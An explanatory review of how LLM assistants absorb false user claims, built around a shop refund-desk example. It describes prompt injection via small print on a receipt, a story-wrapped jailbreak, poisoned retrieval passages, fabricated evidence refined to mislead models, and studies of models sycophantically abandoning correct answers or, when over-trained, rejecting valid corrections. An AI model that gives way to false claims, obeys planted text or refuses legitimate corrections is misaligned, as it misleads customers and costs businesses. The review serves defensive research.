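# Defending large language models against false claims supplied by users

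## What false-information injection is and where the false claims end up

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build chat assistants, search tools and software agents on these models, and users supply much of the text the models work from, some of it false. False-information injection means supplying a system with false claims so that it repeats them or acts on them.

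For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The shop allows refunds for 30 days, but on day 60 a customer repeatedly tells the assistant that the period is 90 days. The customer may be lying, misremembering, or thinking of another shop's policy, but the assistant receives the same words in each case.

Three other problems look similar to false-information injection. Prompt injection, in the narrow sense, plants instructions in text that a model reads. For example, a customer uploads a receipt with a line in small print telling the assistant to approve the refund. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something outside the limits its developer set, as when someone wraps a request for help with forging a receipt in a short story about a forger. In hallucination, the model makes up a false claim that nobody supplied.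 If asked about refunds without access to the policy, it may write "60 days" because refund policies often contain figures like that.

People in the field disagree about these borders. The US standards agency NIST (2025) maintains a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning. An earlier edition classed jailbreaking as prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Some definitions of prompt injection also cover the 90-day claim, because they include any input that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The borders are unclear because, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, with no inherent distinction between data and instructions.

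The narrow sense is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. If a developer could perfectly stop a model from obeying anyone else's orders, the small print on the receipt would no longer work, but the 90-day claim would be as effective as before because it is a statement, not an order, and appears where customers normally make statements.

### Misinformation in the industry's list of risks

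The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranking of the ten most serious risks in language-model applications. It classes all false answers as "misinformation", whatever their cause. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* names hallucination as a major cause and explains that overreliance, users' failure to check what they read, makes the damage worse. In its first example, which is similar to the refund desk, Air Canada's chatbot gave travellers wrong information and the airline lost the resulting lawsuit.

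The August 2026 edition moved the entry from ninth place to seventh. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the entry now covers incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Workflows and agent actions matter for an assistant that can pay out money without human involvement.

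OWASP also compared practitioners' votes with a record of real incidents for the first time. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The vote carried three quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incidents one quarter. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. This is decent evidence that wrong answers do real damage, but much weaker evidence about false-information injection, because the entry's causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data, and the ranking does not show how many incidents began with a user's false claim.

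### Context, parametric knowledge and retrieval

A model can draw an answer from its parametric knowledge or from its context. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without a source. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and doesn't change until somebody trains or edits the model again. The context is all the text the model is given when it writes an answer: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, notes from earlier conversations, documents, and results from other software. Whatever the user types goes into the context.

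Researchers can distinguish the influence of the context from that of a model's parametric knowledge, which it learned in training. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) first tests a model on a multiple-choice question with no document, to establish what the model learned in training, and then repeats the question with a document that argues for a wrong option. If the answer changes from right to wrong, the context has overridden the parametric knowledge.

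The refund desk case is harder than that test because a small shop's refund period probably never appeared in the training data, or appeared in an old version. The model therefore has no reliable knowledge of its own to check the customer's claim of 90 days against. The correct figure, like the false one, has to come from the context.

The usual way of getting it there is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching passages from a document store and placing them in the context before the model answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide the process into six stages, which for the shop would run roughly like this:

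1. The shop has sources: policy pages, product manuals, old support tickets.
2. Ingestion software cuts them into short passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A customer asks about returning shoes after six weeks. Retrieval software converts the question in the same way, picks the passages with the closest numbers, and may then re-order them with a second, slower comparison.
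4. Another step pastes the winning passages into the context beside the question.
5. The model writes an answer.
6. The system delivers it, and staff repair whatever turns out to have been wrong.

Nothing in the third stage checks whether a passage is true. A passage that gives the period as 90 days is about as close to the customer's question as one that gives it as 30 days.

### Four destinations for the 90-day claim

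A false claim first enters the context of the current conversation, and often it goes no further. If a shop's assistant accepts it, the shop pays a refund it does not owe, or the customer leaves with a promise that a clerk later refuses to honour. The harm then falls on the shop or the customer. The claim disappears when the conversation closes, but any payment has still been made, so some tests now look at actions as well as answers. *Beyond Belief* (2026) shows models false messages and offers them a choice of actions that includes submitting a form and sending a payment.

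Many assistants also keep notes about each user and load them into later conversations. If the assistant writes "refund period: 90 days" in this customer's notes, every future conversation with the customer starts with the false figure in the context until somebody deletes the note. The harm is still limited to the shop and this one customer, but the figure now looks like an established fact, whereas in the original conversation anyone could see that it came from the customer. Recording provenance, meaning who supplied a piece of information, when and by what route, guards against this. The note "customer stated on 3 March that the period is 90 days" is true even though the customer's claim is false.

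Users can supply false information without malice, simply because they are mistaken. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) studies *sycophancy*, a common tendency in chat models to agree with the user, in models with memory. Its simulated users sincerely hold a misconception, assert it as fact and persist when challenged, but are instructed not to be over-the-top aggressive.

A third destination is a shared store that the assistant reads when answering any customer. The shop might save resolved chats as help articles, which would add the false figure to the store without any further action by the customer. An attacker might also deliberately write a poisoned passage, which is designed to be retrieved for a certain question and to give a false answer. The false claim can then harm customers who never met the attacker, as well as the shop, which may have to explain the error to all of them. The harm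 lasts until someone removes the passage and any articles that staff or software derived from it.

This third route also complicates the standard advice. OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation lists RAG first among its remedies, with verified information from trusted databases. That is sensible against hallucination, but it depends on the database being a trusted store, a body of documents or facts that only approved people can change. If customers can write to the store, RAG can pass their false claims to the model. Researchers have studied attacks on stored knowledge far more than ways to protect it. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 begin by corrupting stored knowledge, while only 4 of the 56 defence papers work mainly on what enters the store, where it came from, or how to trace and repair it afterwards.

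False claims can also end up in training data. Developers collect ratings, corrections and transcripts from users and train later versions of a model on them. If customers mark "30 days" as a bad answer and "90 days" as a good one, and enough of those ratings remain in the training set, the false figure can become parametric knowledge. Everyone who uses the new model is then exposed to it, possibly including customers of other shops that the same developer serves. The exposure lasts until the developer retrains, edits or replaces the model, and there is no single passage to delete. One customer's thumbs-down may well have no effect, and finding out how many ratings an attacker needs would take experiments.

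### Why the system cannot simply distrust users

A support assistant cannot help customers if it ignores their factual claims to avoid being misled. Customers might say that a parcel arrived crushed, that their shoes are a size too small, or that they are allergic to latex. Such statements are mostly true, but they concern private matters that the shop has no database to check, so the assistant has to accept most of them.

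I think dividing claims by subject solves much of the problem, but not all of it. Customers are the authority on their own shoes and the shop is the authority on its refund period, but users are sometimes right about the shop too. Suppose the shop extended refunds to 90 days for December purchases, but nobody updated the policy page in the trusted document store. A customer who was emailed the announcement is correct, and an assistant that relies on the old page will confidently give her a wrong answer. A harder case is a customer who says a clerk promised him 90 days on Tuesday. His claim is about the shop, and it may be true and may even oblige the shop to pay, but only a record of the conversation can settle it.

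Any defence can fail by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Making a system more suspicious reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second, unless the system has evidence about whether the claims are true.

### Permissions, measures and attackers

The developers of OWASP's list have largely given up on the idea of a model that nobody can deceive. In OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for security that assumes AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do. Two kinds of permission provide much of that control. A read permission covers what a user may obtain from the system, such as order details or a refund of a certain size. A write permission covers what a user may change in the system for later or for others, such as a note in memory or an article in the help store. An ordinary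 customer of the shop might read his own orders and write only to his own notes, while a policy manager can write to the refund page. In principle, withholding write permission keeps a user's false claims out of the last three destinations. It doesn't keep them out of the first, the assistant's context, because anyone who can type to the assistant can put a claim there.

Two numbers measure how well a defence works. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. If a tester plants false answers to 50 policy questions and the assistant repeats 20 of them, the rate is 40%. Clean accuracy is the share of questions the system answers correctly when nobody is attacking. Both are needed, because an assistant that declines every question has an attack success rate of zero but also a clean accuracy of zero. Even together, they will not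 reveal that a defence rejects all valid corrections if the clean test includes no customers who make them, like the customer with the December announcement.

Test results also depend on whether the simulated attacker is adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and change the attack to suit it. Suppose the shop discards any stored passage that reads oddly. This filter might do very well against clumsy forgeries, but an attacker who knows about it will write a fluent passage in the shop's house style. Across the literature, Xu and colleagues find that recent poisoned text is fluent and fits its surroundings, while many defences still rely on detecting anomalies. They recommend testing each defence against an attacker who knows all of its non-secret details, which they found few studies do.

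### Six defences and where they act

Surveys classify the defences in different ways. *A Survey on Proactive Defense Strategies Against Misinformation in Large Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on preventing false output rather than detecting it afterwards, and groups the defences into three pillars. "Knowledge credibility" covers cleaner training data, edits to facts inside a model, and retrieval from verified sources. "Inference reliability" covers training and text-generation methods that favour factual answers, including self-checks. "Input robustness" covers screening and hardening user input.

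The framework is useful for organizing the topic, but its numbers can't be relied on. The survey cites a general review of RAG for its claimed 42–63% advantage over conventional detection, and a paper on distilling models' ability to evaluate themselves for its claim that misinformation detectors have a 38.7% miss rate. What looks like leftover chatbot output, "Here's the combined and slightly condensed version", appears just above the conclusion. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they largely leave out social measures such as human moderation, and that the lack of common benchmarks limits comparisons between methods.

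The three pillars offer the refund desk little help with identifying the customer, controlling who may write to the store, or undoing the damage. Xu and colleagues do cover access control and tracing bad answers to stored passages, but they exclude attacks that stay within the user's own prompt, which is where the 90-day claim starts.

Covering all four destinations therefore requires a longer list, which includes two kinds of score. A credibility score estimates how likely a claim, document or source is to be right. A reputation score estimates how much to trust a user or contributor, based on past conduct or credentials.

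| Defence | Place in the pipeline | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring credibility | When a claim arrives, or after retrieval and before the model answers | A claim, document or source, with its provenance | A credibility score, which the system uses to rank, discount or drop the item |
| Tying permissions to reputation | Before a request reaches the model, a tool or a store | The user's credentials and past conduct | A reputation score, and the read and write permissions that go with it |
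| Controlling what the system stores | Between the conversation and memory, shared stores or training data | A proposed note, document or rating, with its provenance | Acceptance, rejection, a hold for review, or storage for that user alone |
| Constraining the answer with trusted knowledge | While the system assembles the context and the model writes | The question, the user's claims and passages from the trusted store | An answer that keeps to the trusted store, or an admission that the store has none |
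| Checking the answer | After the model writes, before the system sends the answer or acts on it | The draft answer or action, and the evidence for it | Release, correction, refusal or referral to a person |
| Logging, tracing and repair | Alongside every stage, with repair after a failure | Records of claims, writes, retrieved passages, answers and actions | The source of a bad answer, a list of who received it, and a way to reverse the change |

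## How readily undefended models accept false claims

To judge how much a defence helps the shop, we need to know how often an undefended assistant still gives the right figure when a customer insists on 90 days. Researchers have run versions of this test since 2023, using trivia and exam questions instead of refund policies. They usually start with a question the model answers correctly, have a simulated user argue for a wrong answer, and then ask the question again. Papers in this field call a model's answer its "belief", but the word need not mean anything more than that.

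### Arguing a model out of a right answer

*The Earth is Flat because…* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) established a test design that later studies followed. The researchers took 1,500 questions that GPT-4 could answer, such as who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. GPT-4 then wrote a false answer to each (Noah instead of Jonah) and messages arguing for it. In conversations of up to four turns, a simulated user first asserted the false answer, then either repeated it or supported it with made-up logic, made-up credentials or an appeal to emotion. After each turn, the researchers asked the original question again as multiple choice, and kept that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not affect later replies. They scored these answers rather than the chat replies because a model could agree in the chat out of sycophancy.

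The misinformed rate is the share of initially right answers that had become wrong by the fourth turn. It was 20.7% for GPT-4, 50.1% for the GPT-3.5 model then behind ChatGPT, and 78.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Much of this effect came from the bare assertion in the first turn, after which between 4.1% and 63.4% of the models' right answers became wrong. Among the styles of argument, false logic worked best, producing the highest rate in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. All five models are now obsolete, but later researchers have kept the study's design.

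*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) repeated the procedure on six newer but still modest models. Its 1,236 yes/no questions covered general knowledge, medical research and whether a given post is hateful. Under the 2023 style of persuasion, GPT-4o-mini kept 71.7% of its right answers on average, while Llama 3.2-3B kept 3.5%. Model size did not reliably predict resistance, as the 7B version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 kept 49.3% and the 72B version kept 32.5%.

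The six models did worst on medical questions, where they kept 18.0% of their right answers, against 43.5% on general knowledge. Even GPT-4o-mini fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Models may give way more readily on subjects they know less about. The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, but the six models they tested may have been less confident.

The paper does not clearly explain how it re-asked the questions. The main text describes a separate yes/no prompt that stays out of the chat history, while an appendix describes the final check as re-asking the question "without any persuasion content". If the check had left all the persuasion out of the context, it could hardly have detected any effect, because chat messages do not change a model's parameters. The changed answers almost certainly come from checks made with the arguments still in the context,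 so they are evidence only about a single conversation.

In the conversations whose timing Huang and colleagues break down, 61.8% of the changes in answers came after the first message, which asserted the false claim without arguing for it. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19.4% came at that point, and nearly half came after the second message, usually the first to contain an argument. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence alongside its answer, because doing so is thought to make people hold to their answers more firmly. This lowered resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

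### Accepting valid corrections

A model can also fail by keeping a wrong answer when a user corrects it. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured both faults in nine models using a framework called DuET-PD. Their multiple-choice questions came partly from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam across academic and professional subjects, and partly from a set about safety. After the model answered, a simulated user spent three turns arguing for a wrong option if the answer was right, or for the right option if it was wrong. The share of right answers the model abandoned measures gullibility, and the share of wrong answers it corrected measures receptiveness.

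On the MMLU-Pro questions, a selection of the results looks like this:

| Model | Right before any persuasion | Right answers lost to false claims | Wrong answers mended by valid corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9% | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1% | 71.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5% | 85.8% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained only to resist | 36.5% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
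| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained to resist and to accept | 37.5% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the questions correctly at first and 27.32% under misleading persuasion, so it lost about half of its right answers. The paper's discussion mistakenly treats the 27.32% given in its abstract as the share of right answers that GPT-4o kept, which would mean it lost about three quarters of them.

Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer almost every time, whether the user was right or wrong, so after three messages its answer was effectively the user's. GPT-4o was more selective, accepting valid corrections 34 percentage points more often than falsehoods. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because GPT-4o received valid corrections only on questions it had got wrong. It probably had weaker knowledge of those questions, so it might have changed its answers more readily even without weighing the user's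 claim at all.

Tan and colleagues also found that the first persuasive message had the largest effect and that later ones added less. A filter that responds only to long, insistent arguments would therefore miss much of the damage. The messages don't need to contain good arguments either. Bare repetition made the open models abandon 76.0% of their right answers across both question sets, slightly more than messages citing evidence did (74.0%). The two OpenAI models abandoned 32.2% after repetition and 40.9% after cited evidence.

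A test needs to include both users who make false claims and users who offer valid corrections. Training Llama-3.1-8B only on examples of resisting false claims reduced its losses to false claims from 96.7% to 6.6%, but it also reduced the model's acceptance of valid corrections from 98.7% to 14.4%. A test with only false claims would have missed the second effect. The retrained model would usually reject a correction from a customer who had been emailed the December extension. Mixing in examples of accepting corrections restored most of the model's receptiveness, but on these questions it also restored most of its gullibility.

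Huang and colleagues retrained GPT-4o-mini on conversations in which it had given way to false claims. It then kept 98.6% of its correct answers. They checked that the model still knew the facts, but their simulated users never offered a valid correction, so the result doesn't show whether the model weighs users' claims well or ignores them.

### False premises mentioned in passing

Customers often assert a false claim while asking about something else, as in "Since I have 90 days, where do I send the shoes?", which misstates the return period. *Battling Misinformation* (Sakib, Das and Ahmed, 2025) tested this form on eight small open models. One prompt stated that the sun rises in the west and then asked how long the day lasts. Prompts opened with "As we know", "I think" or "I guess" to vary how sure the user sounded, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply corrected the falsehood. An attack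 counted as successful if the reply did not correct the falsehood, a looser standard than requiring the model to repeat the attacker's answer.

When users introduced false claims with "As we know", the share that models failed to correct ranged from 4.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.7% for Falcon 7B. Six of the eight models corrected more false claims when the user said "I think" instead. The other two corrected fewer, with the uncorrected share rising to 7.7% for Llama 3.1 and from 52.6% to 91.9% for Microsoft's Phi 3.

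Some of these failures are debatable. The five most successful prompts include the claim that the Amazon is the world's longest river, which some sources support, and the claim that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome. The chapel is in Vatican City, which lies entirely inside Rome. A model that names the chapel's architect without correcting its location has made no mistake that would worry a shop.

Llama 3.1 8B let 4.8% of false claims pass in the false-premise study, but gave up 96.7% of its right answers on the exam questions of Tan and colleagues. Many of the false premises contradict common knowledge, whereas the model gets most of the exam questions wrong unaided. The user also mentions the falsehood only once in the first test, but states three times in the second what the correct answer "actually" is. Neither study can separate the effects of these differences, so no single figure can sensibly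 describe how gullible a model is. A false claim about a small shop's refund period is probably more like the exam questions than the common-knowledge premises, because the model has little knowledge of its own to check it against.

### Fabricated evidence

A more determined customer might invent a leaked staff memo about the 90 days. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such fabricated evidence with a framework called MisBelief. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into 4,800 false claims, some blatant and some subtle distortions. It then acted as a planner that drafted evidence for each claim, a reviewer that looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a refiner that rewrote the evidence to remove them. It repeated the reviewing and rewriting for several rounds. The tested model read the claim with its evidence and rated its belief from 1 (strongly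 disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

Without evidence, GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average score of 1.94. First drafts of evidence lowered the average to 1.72, so they were worse for the attacker than no evidence. One round of refinement raised it to 3.57, and three rounds raised it to 3.91. The average for blatant falsehoods also rose, from 1.19 to 2.86, but stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

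In the paper, GPT-5's belief score rose by 85.4% after one piece of refined evidence. The average increase across models, with the full set of evidence, was 93.0%. These figures are relative increases in the score, not levels of belief or shares of claims accepted. They make the effect sound larger than it is because the scale starts at 1. For example, a model that moves from 1 to 2 has doubled its score but still disbelieves the claim.

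Reasoning before answering did not help. Qwen-turbo, whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off, gave the subtlest claims a score of 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reason builds on whatever premises it receives and favors those that fit together. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one model.

It is also unclear how much of a fault a score of 3.91 is. Human experts gave the fabricated evidence an average credibility of 3.79 out of 5 and judged 89.5% of it credible. A person or model that cannot look anything up might reasonably lean towards believing a well-reported story. MisBelief contains only false claims, so its scores cannot show whether models would rate true claims with honest evidence any higher, which makes it hard to tell gullibility from ordinary trust.

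### Newer models and elementary facts

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested stronger models on much plainer facts, such as that the Earth is not flat, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. The study covered eight models available in October 2025 and then eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Over up to 20 turns, the user disputed the facts without evidence by appealing to friendship, arguing that a system trained on text cannot really know anything, or using the model's earlier concessions against it.

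Every model accepted a false claim in at least one conversation. Appeals to trust and partnership were enough to persuade the 2025 models, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the 2026 models rejected those appeals and gave in only to the philosophical arguments, or after the user began to criticise how the models argued.

This establishes that such failures happen but provides almost no evidence of how often. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as failing if it failed even once. They also counted a model as giving way if it openly suspended judgment, though not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the fact. They therefore put declining to say whether 2 + 2 = 4 in the same class as asserting that 2 + 2 = 5. Those failures are very different at the refund desk, where an assistant that withholds judgment can pass the customer to a clerk,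 while one that confirms 90 days has made a promise. The comparison between generations is also rough because the paper describes its script as identical for every model in some places and as adapted to the replies in others.

Still, the direction is encouraging. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. They also cite Anthropic's account of training Claude Opus 4.7, which was released after their tests, on data meant to make it less likely to give in when users push back. But progress has not been uniform. On the safety questions of Tan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 94.2% of its right answers when given false claims, compared with 80.6% for the older Llama-3-8B. The newer Qwen and Mistral models also did worse than their predecessors.

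### From stated answers to refunds

All six studies record what a model writes, and none gives it money to spend. Wan and colleagues come closest to testing conduct, with 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, that they put to models before and after supplying fabricated evidence. GPT-5 changed 29% of its suggestions and Qwen2.5-72B changed 37.6%, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once, so false evidence can affect recommendations as well as ratings. But an assistant might write "90 days" and never call the refund software, or express doubt and pay anyway. Only tests of actions, like *Beyond Belief*, can show whether what a model does matches what it writes.

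In most of the tests, the user also contradicts something the model learned in training. The shop's assistant would normally have a policy page in its context stating 30 days, which could make it much harder to mislead than the models tested here. Without the page, it might do worse than any of them, since most of these experiments start from questions that the model can already answer.

A developer's standing instructions also affect how well models resist false claims, but the size of the effect is unpredictable. When Huang and colleagues told models to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, the share of right answers that GPT-4o-mini kept rose from 60.1% to 95.0% on questions that had tripped models up before. Llama 3.3-70B's share rose only from 13.1% to 39.2%. Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a more balanced instruction, to accept correct information and avoid being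 swayed by the rest, and its losses on the exam questions fell only from 96.7% to 94.8%. A model tested without such instructions can therefore accept false claims at a very different rate from the same model inside a product.

These experiments don't measure how often the strongest models of 2026 accept false claims. GPT-5 is the most capable model with graded scores, and newer models appear only in the core-beliefs study, which records only whether a failure ever occurs. A shop that needs a rate would do better to test its own assistant with the real policy page in place. Some testers would insist on 90 days and others on the genuine December extension, and the shop would count refunds as well as replies.

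## Scoring the credibility of claims and sources

A shop could check what customers say before its assistant uses it, rather than relying on the model to resist false claims. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) describes credibility scoring as a two-step process. Software first detects credibility signals, which are small pieces of evidence such as biased wording, a logical fallacy or the reputation of a web domain. It then combines them into a score, which may be a number or a label such as "low", though a claim with a low score can still be true.

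### From a message to an action

Suppose a customer writes on 1 July that she bought her shoes on 2 May, that they are a size too small, that a clerk told her by phone that she would get a refund, and that the refund period is 90 days anyway. She adds that the shop is the worst she has ever dealt with.

The system first splits the user's message into separate claims and drops those that no evidence could settle, such as an opinion of a shop. It then looks for evidence about each remaining claim. A judge, usually another language model, compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict or a score. Finally, a rule determines from that result whether the system accepts the claim, asks for more information, flags the claim for staff, or ignores it.

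| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bought the shoes on 2 May | The order record gives the same date | Supported | Accept |
| The shoes are too small | None, and the shop could not have any | Cannot be checked | Accept |
| A clerk promised a refund | No record of the call | Cannot be checked | Ask when she called, then flag for staff |
| The refund period is 90 days | The policy page gives 30 days | Refuted | Ignore, and answer from the policy page |

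Two of these claims get the same verdict but lead to different actions because the stakes differ. The shop loses very little if it is wrong about a shoe's fit, but a false promise would cost it a refund.

### Why "cannot be checked" is a separate verdict

A system with only two verdicts would have to call the clerk's promise true or false, and would probably call it false, because a judge easily treats a lack of supporting evidence as evidence against a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it, gives its judge a strict rule to prevent this. The judge must answer "insufficient" if the evidence does not mention something, and may answer "refuted" only if a statement contradicts the claim. According to the paper, the judge overcounts false claims without this rule.

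*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts a substantive absence of evidence as "refute", on the grounds that the burden of proof in science lies with whoever makes the claim. It uses "uncertain" only when relevant evidence exists but is inconclusive. This may suit scientific claims, but at the refund desk it would count a customer's complaint that their shoes pinch as refuted whenever there was no evidence for it. A shop may still decide that customers must prove what a clerk promised them, but it would do better to put that requirement in the final rule, where staff can see and change it, than in the definition of "false".

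Models often fail to distinguish claims that the evidence refutes from claims they lack the evidence to judge. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. In one test they removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The 9B version of Qwen 3.5 still gave a definite verdict on 43 claims, 32 of which it labelled "refuted". The 27B version gave a definite verdict on 21 and labelled 14 of them "refuted".

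Many of the definite verdicts matched those of the fact-checkers, perhaps because the models drew on parametric knowledge or because a passage happened to be relevant. Others were plainly wrong. One version of the system, which used several model calls to propose and audit evidence, cited a passage about a prank website called React 365 to refute the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals.

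A more cautious judge makes fewer mistakes of this kind but declines to rule on more claims it could have settled. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the right evidence, the 27B model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims and was right on 156, while the 9B model gave that answer on 93 and was right on 186. The 27B model did not confirm that two named men had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage reporting the sentences did not name them. The comparison may be unfair to the larger model, since the researchers had developed the prompt on the smaller one. They also ran both models in compressed form with reasoning switched off.

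A companion study separates failures to find evidence from failures to use it. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a 9B model small stores of evidence, in which a single search found everything needed for 226 of 228 claims. The system still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge declined to decide on 15 of those 33, and the program's own rules overturned a definite verdict on the other 18.

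One of those rules allows a "supported" verdict only if the judge marked at least one passage as supporting the claim. In one case the judge reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported", which the rule changed to "not enough information". Such rules catch inconsistent answers, but on the AVeriTeC claims they lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65.0%.

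Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, replaced the small document stores. A shop's few dozen policy pages are closer in size to the small stores, so its scorer will probably find the right page but sometimes misread it.

Open-web claims are much harder. The winning system in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest scored 0.33, according to the leaderboard in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). A correct verdict counted only if the system had also found adequate evidence, and entrants had to use open models and take less than a minute per claim, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the contest scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which are the claims a refund desk most needs to recognise.

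Stronger models with web access may still need a good evidence store. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, some with reasoning or web search. It compared their performance with and without article summaries from the researchers' own retrieval system, and concluded that models need curated context to fact-check political claims reliably.

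### Scoring by source

When a system cannot check a claim directly, it can still consider the claim's source. The simplest method gives each type of source a fixed weight. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply a document's similarity to the question by its source's weight. If a shop gave its policy pages a weight of 1 and customer reviews 0.4, a review with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.36 and a policy page with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.8. The policy page would rank first even though the review is more similar to the question.

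On 120 health documents, this raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%. The test assumed that metadata, the labels attached to a document, shows which sources are unreliable. But if a customer's claim is saved in the help store under the shop's name, it gets the same weight as the shop's own statements.

Language models favour some sources even without an explicit credibility score. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting statements from invented sources and found that they preferred statements from sources presumed to be more credible. But repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference, and instructions in the prompt did not sufficiently fix this. Software can avoid some of this problem by computing and applying a credibility score before the model receives any text.

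Companies also sell ratings of websites. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) promotes the ratings of 35,000 publishers and the list of debunked claims that the company licenses to technology companies. In a test of 30 prompts about Russian false claims, ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, and a model using NewsGuard's data never did. NewsGuard was testing its own product on the kind of claim it already tracks, and it reported no test of whether the filters block true claims. The ratings cover news and information publishers, so they would not help check a claim about a shop's refund period.

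### AuthRank

Fixed weights require someone to judge every type of source in advance. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a document's credibility from the support it receives from other documents. The paper covers cyber threat intelligence, meaning reports about hacking groups and their tools, where claims are often too new to check and forgers can imitate the style of genuine reports.

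AuthRank adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, in which a page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it. Jia and colleagues describe three ways to draw the links:

- **Explicit citations** connect a document to the works it cites. Threat reports seldom contain them, and an author may cite a document in order to refute it.
- **Inferred citations** come from a language model, Gemma 2-27B, which reads two documents and estimates from 0 to 1 how far one continues the other. The estimate becomes the weight of a link from the later document to the earlier one.
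- **Entailment links** connect individual claims. If claim A entails claim B, meaning that B must be true if A is, a smaller model adds a link from A to B. This separated planted claims from genuine ones well, but the researchers found it hard to turn claim scores back into document scores.

They report results only for inferred citations. The score of document *i* is:

α(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ] × α(j)

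Here *n* is the number of documents, and the first sum covers every document *j* that links to *i*. The fraction in brackets is the share of *j*'s total outgoing link weight that goes to *i*. With β set to 0.85, every document starts with 0.15/n and gets the rest of its score from documents that link to it.

Suppose a document store holds the shop's 30-day policy page, two later help articles that build on it, and a forged page giving 90 days. Each document starts with a score of 0.15/4, or 0.0375, and the forged page keeps that score because nothing links to it. The policy page gets 0.0375 + 0.85 × (0.0375 + 0.0375), or about 0.101, nearly three times the forged page's score. But if the forger adds two later articles that build on the forged page, it and the policy page both score 0.0675.

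AuthRank then makes two corrections. Once a document passes a chosen age, it loses one percentage point of its score for each further month. The system also adds the average score of the author's earlier documents, so that a new report by an established author does not start with the lowest score. It then rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. When a question arrives, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs, keeps the half with the highest AuthRank, and instructs the model to take the scores into account.

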